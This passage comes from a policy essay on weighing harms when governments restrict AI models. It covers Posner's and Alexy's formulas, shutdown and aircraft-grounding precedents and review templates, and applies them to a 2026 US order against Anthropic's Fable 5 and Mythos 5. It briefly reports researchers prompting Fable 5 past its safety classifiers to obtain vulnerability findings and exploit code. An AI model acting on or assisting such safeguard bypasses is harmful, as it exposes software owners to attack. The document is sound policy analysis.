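The judge grants the injunction only if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. If the plaintiff has a 40 per cent chance of winning, Hp must be more than one and a half times Hd. If the harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than even chance. The judge adds harm to third parties to Hp if refusing the injunction would cause it, and to Hd if granting the injunction would.

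Posner's rule resembles the comparison of p × r × H with C, but P is the chance that one party is legally in the right, while p is the chance that something bad will happen. Posner also multiplies the harm of acting by the chance that the injunction is a mistake. This makes sense for a defendant who, if it did break the contract, has little right to complain about having to honour it. But the users of a withdrawn model did nothing wrong and lose their service even if the danger turns out to be real, so their harm should count in full. The difference hardly matters when the danger is unlikely, because at 5 per cent Posner's rule would still count 95 per cent of the harm, but at 80 per cent it would count only a fifth.

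Posner also counts only harm that money cannot put right after the trial. The distributor had to post a $5 million bond, from which Hospital Products could claim if the injunction proved wrong. Federal agencies do not have to post a bond, and a programmer or clinic that loses a model for ten days will rarely have anyone to claim compensation from. An official should therefore count a loss even if somebody could in theory repay it.

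### Alexy's weight formula

Many harms have no price, so courts usually weigh them in words. Alexy (2003) tries to structure this weighing in *On Balancing and Subsumption*. A judge first decides whether the measure interferes with a right lightly, moderately or seriously. The judge then uses the same scale to decide how badly the competing interest would suffer without the measure, so the test includes the harm of inaction.

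The German Constitutional Court's ruling on tobacco illustrates the scale. The court regarded compulsory health warnings as a light interference with producers' freedom to pursue their trade. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference. Because the health risks of smoking are serious, the court found it obvious that the warnings were justified.

Alexy gives the three steps the values 1, 2 and 4. He adds the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, with 1 for reliable, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. The full formula also includes the abstract weight of each principle, since life, for example, matters more than general freedom of action. If these abstract weights are equal, they cancel out, which leaves

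W = (I₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × R₂)

I₁ is the severity of the interference, and R₁ is the reliability of the evidence for it. I₂ is the severity of the harm without the measure, and R₂ is the reliability of the evidence for that harm. The measure passes if W is less than 1, but if W is greater than 1, the right prevails and the measure fails.

Suppose an authority withdraws a model that many small firms use for their daily work. The interference is moderate (2) and certain (1). The authority fears a serious attack (4), but it has only one anonymous report that nobody has checked or refuted (¼).

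| Evidence of the danger | Calculation | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked report | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ¼) | 2 | The measure fails |
| A second tester repeats the attack | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) | 1 | Tie |
| Several independent tests and signs of preparation | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1) | ½ | The measure passes |

Balancing does not settle a tie, which Alexy treats as a case of discretion. A court should then accept whatever the authority chooses. The second tester's result has moved the decision on withdrawal from the judge to the official, but it has not shown that withdrawal is right.

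The formula can also show what a decision assumes. Alexy applies it to the German court's ruling that upheld a ban on cannabis on only plausible evidence that the ban was needed. Even if the danger to public health was serious, its weight in the formula is only 4 × ½ = 2, so the ban was proportionate only if it interfered with liberty at most moderately. Similarly, an authority that withdraws a model on plausible evidence assumes that nobody will suffer a serious interference. If patients depend on the model, that is probably false, and the authority needs either reliable evidence or an exception for the hospitals.

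Critics object that "light", "moderate" and "serious" only rank harms. Nothing shows that a serious interference is four times as bad as a light one, so multiplying and dividing the values may produce an answer that depends on the numbers chosen. Alexy largely accepts their starting point, and writes that the numbers only illustrate a structure and that the real premises are judgements. He prefers 1, 2, 4 to 1, 2, 3 because he thinks a right's resistance grows faster than the interference does. According to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, his theory also describes only part of what the German court does, and is a poor fit for the cases in which the court strikes down a statute.

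Alexy's formula handles rare disasters poorly because it accounts for how reliable an assumption is, not how probable the harm is. Experts may have excellent evidence that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, which would make the assumption reliable and give the danger full weight. If the official instead treats the low probability as low reliability, the formula can reduce the danger's weight only to a quarter, when it should fall to a thousandth. The formula therefore works best for harms that are hard to quantify but not very unlikely. For unlikely harms, the official should estimate the probability, p, separately.

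### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

If H is large enough, the decision depends almost entirely on p. If an attack would do $10 trillion of damage and the other figures stay the same, full withdrawal beats doing nothing once p exceeds 1 in 40,000, and it beats the filter once p exceeds about 1 in 7,000. The $150 million of harm to users, which decided the earlier example, has almost no influence. Nobody can tell from a few hours of testing whether p is 1 in 7,000 or 1 in 700,000.

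An official who multiplies imagined catastrophes by tiny probabilities is in the same position as Pascal in Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always raise the promise until the expected value favours paying.

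The evidence requirement is the first protection, because the *Pfizer* ruling excludes conjectural risks from the balance, however large they are. The authority should also treat both sides the same way. If a 1 in 100,000 chance that criminals use the model to cause a disaster counts, so does a similar chance that defenders would have used it to prevent one. Speculative catastrophes often cancel out once they are admitted on both sides. Third, the authority can test its probability estimate by applying the same reasoning to other models. If that reasoning would stop every other leading model, and the authority does not intend that, it probably does not believe the estimate.

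Small probabilities can still matter. Engineers design large dams for floods they expect less than once in a thousand years, because they have rainfall records and know what lies downstream. A 1 in 1,000 chance of mass deaths is a good reason to act when the route to those deaths has been demonstrated.

A pause can be valuable when the harm would be irreversible, because the authority can restore the model later. The benefit depends on what happens during the pause. In the example of the attack on the banks, with no filter available, the 5 per cent probability could come from a report that has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If the report is true, the chance of an attack in the next ten days is 50 per cent, and if it is false, there is no danger. A two-day test would show whether it is true.

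| Plan | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the model for ten days without testing | $150 million |
| Leave it running, test, and withdraw it if the report is true | $228 million |
| Withdraw it for two days, test, and restore it if the report is false | $258 million |

Most of the improvement comes from the test, which has a 90% chance of returning the model to users after two days. Pausing the model during the test, rather than leaving it running, adds only $30 million, because it prevents $60 million of expected harm but costs users $30 million. A pause without a test would provide no information, and a test whose result could not change the decision would be equally useless. If a filter is available immediately, using it during the test and withdrawing the model only if the report proves true is better still, at $276 million.

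These figures support a pause because most of the harm to users ends when the model is restored. In other cases, the harm outlasts the pause. A patient whose stroke goes unnoticed while the model is unavailable does not recover when it returns, and a provider that deletes a customer's data when it withdraws a model cannot give the data back.

A temporary order can also destroy a company. Judge Swygert, dissenting in *American Hospital Supply*, recounts that a first restraining order came on 19 June 1985. Hospital Products then dismissed its employees and was in receivership by 25 June, a week before the hearing on the longer injunction. Posner agreed that the risk of insolvency counts against an injunction, but he did not count everything the shareholders might lose. He included the cost of the bankruptcy proceedings and was unsure how far to protect a carelessly run business. The distinction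 is also useful for AI, because if customers move from a failed provider to an equally good one, society loses less than the provider's shareholders do.

The advice to play safe doesn't help when both acting and not acting could do permanent harm. The official should divide the harm of acting, C, into harm that ends when the model returns and harm that does not, and try to prevent the lasting harm first. For a short withdrawal, keeping the model running for hospitals that cannot manage without it and preserving customers' data may be enough to make the remaining harm reversible.

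### Can rights and lives go on one scale?

The most fundamental objection to balancing is that the two sides cannot be honestly compared. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argues that balancing looks like neutral measurement but hides the moral questions that judges ought to discuss. He also argues that it turns rights into interests like any others, which the government may override whenever enough people benefit.

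Francisco Urbina develops the objection in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017). He calls two things incommensurable in some respect if nobody can judge that one has more of it than the other, or that they have the same amount. When a government stops a newspaper from printing military secrets, a court has to trade some security for some freedom of the press, or the reverse, without a common measure for the two. A broader standard such as "social importance" does not help if it consists of the same incommensurable parts. Urbina adds that rights concern justice, meaning who is entitled to what, which cannot be settled by adding up gains and losses.

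Urbina illustrates the first point with a buyer who wants a large and beautiful house and must choose between a bigger, uglier one and a smaller, prettier one. He thinks the buyer has a reason to take either but no conclusive reason to prefer one overall. Mathews (2021), in *Rights in the Balance*, finds this unrealistic because a buyer can sensibly choose a house that is only slightly less attractive and has twice as many bedrooms. Mathews thinks courts can make the same kind of judgement, and cites the legal scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva, who argues that a judge can compare two concrete options even if the values behind them can't be measured in the same unit.

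That reply is strongest when the options differ greatly in either protection or harm and only slightly in the other, as with a filter that gives five-sixths of the protection for a fifteenth of the harm. It is much weaker when both differences are large, as when a serious threat to a power grid must be weighed against certain harm to several hundred patients.

Other defenders of balancing deny that it has to be measurement. Alexy holds that judges compare the two things' importance from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the things directly, and that people can argue rationally about that importance. Möller, in *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, understands balancing as a moral argument about how much of each value to protect. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, disagrees with both defenders and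 sceptics but also thinks that proportionality can survive the objection. Urbina objects to the moral-argument version on different grounds, arguing that judges who reason about morality without firm legal categories have too much discretion and that nobody can predict what they will decide. Mathews responds that the text of the constitution and earlier cases do constrain judges, if only loosely.

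Urbina's point about justice is more troublesome for AI emergencies. Comparing p × r × H with C adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a measure can pass because it saves banks enough money, even if two patients die when their hospital loses the model. Putting a monetary value on each death would make the sum possible but would not justify letting those two patients die to protect the banks.

An official can avoid much of the problem by keeping deaths and injuries separate from money. In the banks' case, the official would first exempt the hospitals or send them staff, so that nobody is likely to die on either side, and then compare the financial losses. Where lives are at stake on both sides, the official can compare the expected deaths, though it also matters whether the people at risk from the measure had any say or warning.

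Urbina would replace balancing with specific rules that give rights strict priority. Such a rule might forbid any order to cut off a system that a patient's life depends on before a replacement is working. Firm rules are attractive in an emergency because they are quick to apply and hard to argue away under pressure. But they need exceptions, for example if the system is harming the patients, and someone will have to weigh harms to write those exceptions.

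### Are the numbers invented?

Swygert's more practical objection to Posner's formula was that the majority never assigned a value to any of its variables, and never could have. He asked what the formula added if the law remained the same, and feared that it would take away the discretion that trial judges need. Posner had conceded that judges usually cannot quantify the variables. He offered the formula as an aid to analysis that shows how they relate, not as a new legal standard.

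An emergency official is in a similar position. Nobody knows that the chance of an attack on the banks, p, is 5 per cent, but the official only needs to know whether it is above or below a threshold. That threshold depends on the other figures, some of which are easier to estimate. If the experts' guesses range from 1 to 10 per cent, the filter is the best choice across the whole range, so they don't need to agree on a figure. If the guesses range from 5 to 30 per cent, the choice depends on p, and another day of testing may be more useful than further debate. The official should also vary the other figures. For example, if the filter removes only 40 per cent of the danger instead of 50, the threshold falls from 14 per cent to 7.

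An official who has already decided to withdraw the model can still choose an H that justifies the decision, and the result will look more objective than a plain statement of opinion. It helps if one person estimates the danger and another the third-party harm before either sees the total, and if both give ranges to show their uncertainty. But an official who avoids numbers still makes an assumption about p. Someone who says a withdrawal is worth its $150 million cost has assumed that p is at least 2.5 per cent, and writing this down lets others dispute it.

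### How far courts defer on national security

Courts often leave the weighing to the government when it invokes national security. In *Winter*, a dispute over sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court relied heavily on naval officers' judgement of how much the training mattered and lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged.

On 8 April 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges refused Anthropic's request to suspend its exclusion from defence contracts while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, they weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during an armed conflict.

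Neither half of that comparison is a good model for an emergency order. The first covers only the company's money, although contractors and their staff would also lose a tool. The second is the harm of judicial interference, which doesn't depend on how strong the evidence against the company is. A court that weighs a case this way will nearly always side with the government in wartime.

When the same judges upheld the exclusion in September, the majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must determine "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judges have good reason to defer in this way, because officials have secret intelligence and military expertise that judges lack, and voters can hold an elected government responsible if it misjudges a threat.

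Judge Lin of the Northern District of California also accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but she wrote that invoking it is "not a blank check" and examined whether the government's conduct fitted the danger it described. Days before the designation, Secretary Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Just after the designation, his department was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company that the two sides were "very close". It had earlier given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin concluded that none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage, and she found no urgency that excused the failure to hear the company first.

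Lin's method lets a court test a claim of danger without making its own prediction. If a government withdraws a model from hospitals, saying it is too dangerous to run, but keeps using the same version in its own offices, a judge can ask why without seeing secret intelligence. The government should have to explain the difference, though it may have a good reason, such as running the model on a network that outsiders cannot reach.

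Deference makes more sense for some of the four quantities than for others. A government may know more than a court about the probability of an attack (p) and the damage it would do (H). It has less of an advantage on the share of the danger that a measure removes (r), which independent testers can often measure. It has none on third-party harm (C), because hospitals and businesses know better than any security agency what they would lose. A judge who accepts the official's figures for p and H can therefore still ask for the evidence behind r and C, and check whether the official compared the withdrawal with a filter.

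## Time limits, reasons, review and return to service

An official has to repeat the comparison of harms while an emergency measure is in force. A judge who accepts the official's figures on the first day has no reason to accept the same figures three weeks later, when testers have had time to check the danger, engineers may have fixed it, and users have been without the model all that time. Each new comparison should cover only the days still to come, because no later decision can undo the losses users have already suffered.

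In the bank example, a 5 per cent chance of attack is spread evenly over ten days, so full withdrawal prevents an expected $30 million of harm a day, at a cost to users of $15 million. Suppose no filter is available, the banks install the fix one after another, and the cost to users rises as unfinished work piles up.

| Day | Banks still exposed | Expected harm prevented that day | Cost to users that day |
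|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | $30 million | $15 million |
| 5 | Half | $15 million | $18 million |
| 8 | A fifth | $6 million | $20 million |
| 20 | None | Nothing | $25 million |

By the fifth day the withdrawal does more harm than it prevents, even though the jailbreak still works just as well and nobody misjudged anything at the start. New evidence can make that day earlier or later. If a second tester can't reproduce the jailbreak, the withdrawal should probably end at once. If the jailbreak also works against other software the banks use, installing the fix will not end the danger.

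An authority left to itself will tend to lift a measure late. An official who restores a model a day too early may be held responsible for an attack, while a day's delay harms thousands of users who may never complain. An expiry date counteracts this because the measure ends unless someone justifies extending it. Each renewal needs a justification based on current evidence and a reviewer who did not sign the original order.

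The reviewer needs written reasons to check whether they still apply. The authority should hear the provider before issuing the order if time allows, and within a few days if not, because the provider is often the first to know that a fix works. The order should also set restoration conditions, which state what somebody must show before the system may return to service. Without them, the provider has to guess what to repair, and the authority can keep raising new objections.

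### India's rules for internet shutdowns

The Supreme Court of India worked out several of these safeguards in *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India and Ors* (2020), a case about Kashmir. On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut off mobile networks, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley, a day before the Indian government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish her Srinagar edition and went to court. The Supreme Court ruled on 10 January 2020, more than five months after the shutdown began.

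India already had rules, dating from 2017, for orders suspending telecom services. Normally only the top official of a home ministry may issue one. In "unavoidable" circumstances a less senior officer may do so, but the order lapses unless the top official confirms it within 24 hours. An order must contain reasons, and a review committee must examine it within five working days.

The court held that the confirming official must think independently and take account of changed circumstances. It also filled two gaps in the rules. It required the authorities to publish every order, because people cannot challenge an order they have not seen. And because the rules set no maximum length for suspensions, it declared indefinite suspensions unlawful and told the committee to check within seven working days of each review whether the suspension was still proportionate.

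The government's lawyer had said that blocking only social media was impossible. The judges answered that the state should at least have tried to find out whether it was possible. They also told the authorities to consider restoring hospital services, government websites and limited online banking at once in areas where the rest of the internet would stay off.

But the court did not restore internet access. It ordered the authorities to review their own orders, although the government had never produced all of them. The court imposed no penalty for this failure, as the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things points out. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, conclude that the judgment set out sound principles but gave no immediate relief to 12.5 million people.

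Compliance since then has been poor. In May 2020 the Supreme Court of India heard a second case because the government was still limiting Kashmir's mobile internet to slow 2G speeds. The court referred the question to a committee led by the home ministry's top official, and 4G returned only in February 2021. Elsewhere in India, *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) counted 428 shutdowns from 2020 and found that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. The Internet Society describes later orders as vague and lacking a sound legal justification. In November 2020 the government limited each order to fifteen days, but an authority can issue another when the first expires.

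The review committees consist of senior officials of the same government that orders the shutdowns, which may explain some of this. The other weakness is that an authority loses nothing by keeping an order secret. The 24-hour rule is better designed because an order lapses if nobody confirms it. An AI statute could apply the same consequence to every safeguard, so that a provider may restore its model if the authority misses a deadline for giving reasons or completing a review. A clerical error could then return a dangerous model to service, so the authority should be able to reissue a lapsed order once, for a day or two.

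### Grounding aircraft and letting them return

Aviation regulators have more experience with grounding aircraft in an emergency on limited evidence and later returning them to service on stated conditions. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8 on 11 March 2019. Its regulator said only that both crashes involved newly delivered aircraft and happened during take-off, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). The European regulator, EASA, followed on the evening of 12 March. It explained in its directive, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". Canada waited until 13 March for satellite tracking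 data, which showed possible but unproven similarities between the crashes (The Sentinel-Record's *US, Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* (2019)). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted hours later, when it also had new information from the wreckage.

"Cannot be excluded" is a very low standard, and an authority could use it alone to justify grounding almost anything. The European decision rested on firmer facts, since two aircraft of a new type, with fewer than 400 in the world, had crashed in under five months. It is harder to say whether the FAA waited too long. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* reports a government inspector's finding that engineers had urged a grounding while senior officials wanted to wait for better data. One engineer's unfinished estimate put the risk of deaths at 13 times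 the FAA's standard, but other data suggested that the crashes were unrelated. The inspector asked the agency to document how it makes such decisions, according to HSToday.

The American grounding order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is barely two pages long and identifies the legal power, the aircraft and the evidence. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and Boeing could make test flights to certify a new design. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order has no expiry date, but the FAA had to lift it once the emergency no longer required it. The law also requires the agency to begin a formal proceeding immediately after such an order, as the FAA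 noted in the 2020 document of the same title that lifted the ban.

The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. Investigators identified seven safety issues, and FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the checks that followed: software audits, test flights, trials with airline crews, a public consultation, and a review by experts not involved in the original approval. The agency also judged Boeing's compliance itself, a task it often delegates to the company. FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) summarises the conditions for return to service, which the agency set on 18 November 2020. Airlines had to install new flight-control and display software, reroute some wiring, test a sensor, adopt new crew procedures and make a trial flight with each aircraft, and pilots needed new training.

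The 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787, after lithium-ion batteries overheated on two aircraft, was much shorter. The emergency order of 16 January, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), required airlines to modify the battery system "or take other actions" by a method that an FAA manager approved, but no such method existed. A columnist for the trade publication AIN thought the grounding prudent but questioned the meaning of an order that required a repair without describing one.

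The 787 returned to service after 100 days, although investigators still did not know why the batteries had failed. In a second directive, the FAA required three layers of protection. The first made a battery cell less likely to fail, the second stopped a failure from spreading to other cells, and the third put the battery in a sealed steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The agency acknowledged that the grounding had been a significant economic burden and skipped the usual prior consultation so the aircraft could return sooner.

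This approach suits AI well because engineers often cannot explain why a jailbreak works. In the hospital case, a filter could make the attack code harder to get, monitoring could cut off anyone who got it, and the software fix could make the code useless. An authority that insisted on a full explanation first might keep the model offline for months without making the hospitals safer. When the fault is simple, the condition for returning to service can also be simple. In January 2024 the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours of an incident over Portland, and some weeks later it approved an inspection that each aircraft had to pass before returning.

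Aircraft groundings are an imperfect guide to emergency orders against AI models. An airline can pay to move passengers to another type of aircraft, but a hospital may need weeks to approve another model. The FAA also had detailed safety standards and an established certification process for returning the aircraft to service. AI models have neither, so the order has to state what test the model must pass to return to service, or at least who will set that test and by when.

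Attackers, unlike batteries, also adapt. A filter that blocks every known version of a jailbreak may fail within days, so the conditions for returning an AI system to service should include monitoring after its return. However, repairing each 787 took 112 hours of work, while the provider of a hosted model can restore it to a small group first, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and switch it off again within minutes. An authority can therefore accept the risk of an early, partial return more readily than the FAA could.

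### Stopping without leaving a hazard behind

In July 2013 a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters put out the fire and shut down the engine. But the engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the driver had set too few handbrakes to hold the train without them. As the air leaked out, the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

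Stopping an AI agent can go wrong in a similar way. An agent that is moving patient records between two databases may leave both incomplete, and one that adjusts a building's cooling may leave it at the wrong setting. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it leaves open what counts as one. In an ordinary case the provider and its customers could proceed in this order:

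1. Stop the system from accepting new tasks.
2. Telephone the users who cannot manage without it, and agree who will take over each essential task.
3. Let running tasks reach a point where a person can continue them, within a fixed time.
4. Cancel scheduled tasks and revoke the agent's passwords and access keys.
5. Switch the model off, and keep its weights and logs.

If the agent is itself doing the damage, revoking its access comes first and the telephone calls happen at the same time.

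The logs record who used the model and what it did, and a tester needs the exact weights to find out whether a repair works. Both are risky to keep, because thieves may want the weights and the logs contain users' private conversations. The provider should therefore store the weights offline and open the logs only to named investigators. A public warning can mention an interruption without describing the flaw.

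### Secret evidence

In the Kashmir case, the government offered the judges confidential documents that the petitioners could not see. Counsel for one petitioner replied that the court could assume such intelligence existed. The judges did so, and therefore never examined whether it was strong enough to justify the restrictions. However, they held that a person cannot effectively challenge an order that does not state the facts.

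Britain and Canada use closed hearings, in which a security-cleared lawyer tests the secret evidence on behalf of the excluded party. This is better than ignoring the evidence, although the lawyer usually cannot discuss it with the party. Secret material may matter less than a government suggests. In *Bank Mellat* the UK Supreme Court went into closed session for the first time and later said that the secret judgment it had read made no difference to its decision.

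If the evidence is a jailbreak, the authority can put the prompt and outputs in a confidential annex to the order and publish a summary that states the feared harm, who tested the model, and when. If the evidence is an intelligence report that even the provider is not allowed to see, a closed hearing is the least bad option.

### Paying for a mistaken order

An order can be reasonable but mistaken, and the law seldom compensates the people who lose by it. An EU institution normally owes damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the claimant, which excludes most honest mistakes made in a hurry. Bank Mellat won its case but then had to sue the Treasury for its losses. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms in 2019, nearly ten years after the order.

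A general duty to compensate would make officials think harder about the harm their orders cause. But it would also give them a reason to wait, because the authority would pay for false alarms but not for the attacks it failed to prevent. A narrower duty could avoid most of this problem. The state could cover users' costs, such as extra hospital staff, whether or not the order was a mistake, since these users bore a burden to protect others. It could compensate the provider only for days when the state kept the order in force after the evidence no longer supported it.

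### Review after the order

Nearly all of these safeguards can follow the order, so officials facing an attack that could come tonight don't have to hold a hearing first. An Indian officer can cut off a network at once and seek confirmation the next day, the European regulator grounded the 737 MAX without its full consultation, and the EU's interim power over AI models allows a hearing afterwards. The FAA's three-day delay in grounding the plane came from waiting for data, not from a hearing or review.

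Review still takes up the time of the few engineers and testers who are also trying to remove the danger, which is a reason to keep the paperwork short. The template below fits on a page. The examples come from the hospital case, with invented details, and are set after somebody has posted the prompt online.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Power and aim | The statute and section; to stop criminals from using the model to break into hospitals before the software fix is ready in ten days |
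| Measure | By midnight, stop the model from writing working attack code for the named product. The provider chooses the method and must call before stopping anything else |
| Evidence and doubts | Two testers ran the code successfully. Three rival models could not write it. Nobody knows whether criminals have tried the prompt |
| Alternatives rejected | A filter would be enough, but will not be ready until tomorrow |
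| Harm to others | Hospital security teams lose a defensive tool for about a day. Scan reading continues |
| Safe stop | Running tasks have 30 minutes to finish. The provider keeps weights and logs |
| Exceptions | The provider's repair staff and the two testers keep access |
| Expiry | 72 hours after signature |
| Restoration conditions | The named tester fails to get past the filter in a four-hour test, or the hospitals have installed the fix |
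| Confidential annex | The prompt and outputs, for the provider and testers only |
| Contact and appeal | A telephone number that someone answers at night; the competent court and its deadline |
| Signature | Name, office, date and hour |

The review schedule belongs on the same page.

| When | Who acts | What they decide | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | A more senior official | Whether to confirm the order, given anything that has changed | The order lapses |
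| Within 48 hours | A hearing officer who had no part in the order | Whether the facts are right and a narrower measure would do, after hearing the provider and the hospitals | The authority cannot renew the order |
| At 72 hours | The official who signed | Whether current evidence justifies a renewal, with new written reasons | The order expires |
| Every seven days after a renewal | An independent reviewer | Whether the measure is still proportionate at its total length | The order lapses |
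| Within 30 days of the end | The authority | What to publish about the test results, the harm to users and any mistakes | The independent reviewer publishes an account |

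## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, tested step by step

The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 lacked most of the information required by that one-page template. It gave no reasons for the restriction and set no expiry date or restoration conditions. Enough information has since become public to apply the full proportionality test to the order.

Much of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the danger was small. It had filed to sell shares to the public, and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. The government has published very little, and most accounts of its side come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Journalists' reconstructions agree on the main events but disagree about who refused what.

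### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Fable 5 was for the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and passed risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and released it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. A source close to the company told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

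Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the matter during a call with the White House about something else, while a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

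Around 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, the government called the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials and did not agree to the shutdown. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Under its terms, Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before it could give any foreign person anywhere access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

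Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. They resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of trusted American organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days.

### Power and aim

No American statute lets an official simply order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) reviews the alternatives and finds none that officials could have used at once. Emergency economic powers, for example, require the President to declare an emergency over a threat largely from abroad. Export control was the strongest tool available, and it separates people by nationality. He therefore thinks the ban on foreigners resulted from the choice of law and was never the government's real purpose. Officials had first asked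 Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

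Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

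Both grounds apply only if using a hosted model counts as an export. A French programmer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but the model stays on servers in the United States. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but the release has to reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the model's weights, design or source code has received no such release. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would probably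 have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The department has two possible replies. The first is that using a model can reveal some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic can't easily deny this, because it has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distillation and built a classifier into Fable 5 to stop it. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

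The other reply is that a dangerous answer from a model is itself controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick named the models in his letter without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

The government's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom work directly with the weights, and weakest for the millions of ordinary users abroad. The rule on military intelligence is also a poor basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for addressing that concern by requiring a licence for every country.

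The order may have had a better reason behind it than the jailbreak. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites one anonymous source who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had got into Mythos 5. The background makes this plausible. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, but Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

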